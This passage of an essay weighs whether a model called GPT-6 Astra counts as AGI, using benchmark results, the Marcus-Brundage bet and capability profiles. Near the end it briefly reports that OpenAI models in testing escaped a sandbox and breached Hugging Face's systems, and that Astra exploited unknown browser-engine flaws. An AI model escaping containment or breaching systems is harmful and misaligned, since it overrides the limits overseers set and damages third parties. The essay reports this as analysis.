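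This version also handles people with disabilities better. A blind woman fails every task that requires looking at a picture, but most of her failures have a single cause, so counting each one separately would greatly exaggerate how much she lacks. Likewise, forty failures by an AI system would be strong evidence against generality if their causes were unrelated, but only a narrow, though serious, defect if they all came from one faulty image network.

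The second premise was still true at the end of 2026, though how much it proves depends on the task. In November, no leading model could get laundry into a simulated washing machine, but the test required controlling robot fingers by writing code, which many adults can't do. The photograph questions are better evidence because they don't require a body. In October, people scored nearly 40 points higher on them than the best model.

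In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a discussion of the Nature article on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, a reader describes how the statistician Gary Smith asked several models to draw a possum with five of its body parts labelled. They drew the possum well, but the five labels pointed to parts more or less at random, so that "ear" might point to a foot. Another reader replied that this was probably just an engineering issue, because developers had often trained the visual parts of models separately and attached them later. That reader expected models to pass the test within one to three years.

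The engineering explanation may well be right, but it is about how long the failure will last. Even if the fix is simple, current systems will keep failing until someone makes it. The explanation does weaken the claim that the possum proves language models can never be generally capable.

Walsh's challenge has a different problem, which is that there are so many possible tasks that someone who keeps searching will nearly always find one a system gets wrong. The same kind of search would also find human failures, since people can't reliably count the letters on a page at a glance or remember a phone number for long without repeating it. Finding a failure therefore shows that failures exist but not how common they are. To estimate that, testers would have to choose tasks without knowing which ones the system fails, for example by listing everything a hundred people did on an ordinary weekday.

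### What happens as the failures disappear

Developers are fixing many of the known failures. The best scores on the clock and furniture tests, for example, each rose by more than 50 points in about a year. Each improvement removes an example from the case against generality, but critics can replace it with a new one. Whether their case weakens depends on how hard new examples are to find.

Suppose testers write 100 new tasks every year that nearly all adults can do, and keep them secret until the latest models are finished. If models failed 40 of the new tasks in the first year, 15 in the second and 4 in the third, they would by then be about as reliable as people, and the argument would no longer be convincing, even if Walsh could still find an example. If models instead mastered each year's tasks once developers had seen them but kept failing 40 of the next year's, the developers would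 have fixed hundreds of failures without making the systems more general.

Supporters of current AI often accuse critics of moving the standard. The accusation is fair when a critic replaces an easy task with one that most people would fail, such as making a major scientific discovery, or promises that a particular test will settle the matter and then takes that back after a system passes. It is unfair when a critic has always said that a general system should have no unusual trouble with easy tasks and then gives a new example of one.

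Standards can also become less demanding. OpenAI's charter set a high standard for AGI, but according to Android Authority, Brockman said at Astra's launch that AGI had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept," and no test could show that a system falls short of such a concept.

### What people claimed about Astra

Brockman's claims at the launch were narrower than some reports suggested. Android Authority reports that he told journalists, "For me personally, I do think we're there," but did not declare Astra to be AGI on OpenAI's behalf. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he left it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition, then ended the briefing by welcoming everyone to the AGI era. Business Standard notes that OpenAI's launch materials contain no formal claim of AGI.

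Brockman also explained why he was vague. He had once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, but he told Fortune (2026) that it had come in bits and pieces, and that calling Astra the first AGI was reasonable. He linked the start of the era to Astra's ability to operate a computer. TNW misreported both who made the claim and why when it wrote that OpenAI declared the AGI era because of the 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3.

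Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, distinguishes a historical claim from a measurement. The first smartphone lacked many features of later ones, but people now date the smartphone era from about that time. Brockman was making the same kind of claim, predicting what people will say in a few years. This makes his claim easier to defend but less informative. If people do date AGI from Astra, that could be because Astra was generally capable, or because it was an early member of a family whose later systems were. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI".

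Huang's post made the boldest claim with the least support, stating only that AGI had arrived. Business Standard reports that he had already said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, so Astra can't have convinced him. His company also sells the chips that AI developers need, which gives him a commercial interest in the answer.

Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, called Astra the best model the foundation had ever tested, in a statement quoted by Live Science. But Mike Knoop, one of the foundation's founders, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. The foundation had already said when it released ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard.

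ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games cover only a small part of "any skill". ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve them with the Standard harness, and Astra fell well short of solving them with that harness.

Whether Astra learns "as efficiently" as people depends on the measure, which the definition doesn't specify. Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline, but its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. If only energy counts, the human cost falls to less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game, according to ARC Prize's calculation of what a player's brain uses.

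### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

Gary Marcus judged Astra partly by the published terms of a bet he made on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They chose ten tasks and agreed that success at eight by the end of 2027 would be strong evidence of the "general" in AGI. If AI succeeds at eight, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

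They describe four of the tasks as what one might expect of ordinary adults, two as expert work, and four as the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The groups below follow the order of their list.

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it |
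| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; convert mathematical proofs into a form that a program can check |

The tasks can't all be done by completely separate systems, but some adaptation to each is allowed. As a rough guide, Marcus and Brundage suggest up to a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. Judges chosen by both sides will decide the result.

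After Astra's launch, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. His remarks are reproduced in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion. He may be right, but the video game task is closer to completion than his remarks suggest. Astra learned nearly all of the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its earlier reasoning, and it finished Portal in a day. The ARC games are new but very simple. Portal is a full game, but it is old enough that the training data probably includes many descriptions of how to beat it. A complicated game released after Astra's training would be a better test.

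Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts by helping to develop one definition of AGI, then shifting the debate to ten requirements, several of which it says look more like superintelligence. That order of events is wrong, since the bet is older than *A Definition of AGI* and precedes Astra by 20 months. But Forrester is right that the requirements are difficult. A system that could do everything in the first two rows of the table would score six out of ten and lose, and it is hard to think of any person who could do eight.

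The bet is also lenient in leaving out physical tasks, such as making a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, which Marcus and Brundage excluded so that the result wouldn't depend on robotics. A system could win the bet for Brundage and still fail at many things that nearly every adult can do. Failing the ten tasks is weak evidence that a system isn't general, and passing eight would be strong evidence of extraordinary ability, but detecting failures at simple tasks would require a separate test.

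Marcus's other criticisms don't depend on the bet. According to the Mexican business magazine Expansión, he accepts that Astra has made important progress in areas such as programming, but says that it remains below conventional definitions of AGI and that good benchmark results don't show general ability. Astra's scores are impressive, but calling it general is also a claim about tasks nobody has tested it on, so the case for it has the same weakness as the Nature argument.

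### Replacing the label with a profile

One reply is that the question itself is flawed. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the Nature article, describes human-level intelligence as a loose collection of related abilities, so the answer to the question in the article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. It warns that treating intelligence as a single thing is tempting, as the history of intelligence testing shows. It also objects that "AGI" suggests more than "general intelligence" because it brings to mind science-fiction robots.

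A reader of Leiter Reports reaches a similar conclusion through an analogy. Suppose aliens arrived whose favourite pastime was staring at a rock. Some people would call this a game because it was entertainment, and others would disagree because it involved no choices. Nobody would learn anything more about the aliens from the argument. The reader thinks it would be better to invent a new category for the pastime, and that the same is true of AI.

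A capability profile reports each ability separately. It would rate Astra as excellent at mathematics and poor at judging positions in photographs, and both sides of the dispute could accept every entry. It would also be more useful to most buyers than a single overall verdict, since a law firm and a care home need to know about different abilities.

But whoever writes a profile has to choose which abilities to include and how finely to divide them. A single score for "vision" would hide the difference between reading text in an image, which Astra does as well as people, and judging distances. A longer list would show that difference but would still leave out any ability that nobody thought to include. Calling a system "general", though vague, is at least a claim about how it will handle the unexpected.

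The profile also has to specify which system it describes. Another reader of Leiter Reports asks what "it" refers to when people ask whether it is intelligent, since companies decide where one model ends and the next begins. The reader even doubts that a language model is a thing at all, which goes too far because a set of weights is easy to identify. But Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, so a profile that gives a score without naming the harness is incomplete.

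Finally, many decisions require a yes or a no. A hospital with a detailed profile of a system it might use to manage its medicine stocks still has to decide whether the system's planning is good enough. A profile replaces one argument about AGI with many smaller arguments about what each use requires. These are easier to settle because they concern particular tasks, which a company can test in a trial. Settling them doesn't establish whether the system is general, but that may not matter to people who only want to know whether to use it.

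### What has depended on the label

For several years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest early investor, excluded AGI from the technology Microsoft could license. OpenAI therefore had a large financial incentive to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute it. Android Authority reports that Brockman said at Astra's launch that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger for OpenAI. He could therefore say, without affecting anyone's rights, that he personally thought AGI had arrived.

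The most important restriction on Astra limited access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI imposed it because the model had reached the "critical" level in the company's own safety framework. A model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, according to Axios. In testing, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in Google's browser, according to Business Standard. OpenAI based the restriction on a threshold for one dangerous ability, so a profile of a model's separate abilities can lead to a decision without settling whether the model is generally capable.

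A very uneven system can still have large effects. Breaking into a computer network requires skill with code, planning and persistence, but not the ability to judge distances in a street. Because software can run as many copies at once, even a narrow skill can cause damage in many places before anyone notices. In July, OpenAI models in testing escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

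AI research is another example. Siegler, who writes the newsletter Spyglass, argues that AI systems that help improve AI may matter far more than a declaration of AGI. OpenAI told Axios that Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. If such help speeds up research, an AI system could transform its own field while still misreading clocks, though developers could also need less time to fix the remaining weaknesses.

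Bauschard argues that an AI system can make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete long before it satisfies every philosopher's definition of general capability. A take-home essay stops being reliable evidence of a student's own work as soon as software can write a good one, even if that software has trouble with photographs.

An AI system's weaknesses delay its effects mainly in work that requires the skills it lacks. A home-care robot has to lift, wash and tidy, notice when a person is about to fall, and remember next week what upset them today. Being excellent at mathematics won't make up for failing at any of these. Care work could therefore change slowly while software and research change fast, and during those years people would have good reasons to disagree about whether AGI had arrived.
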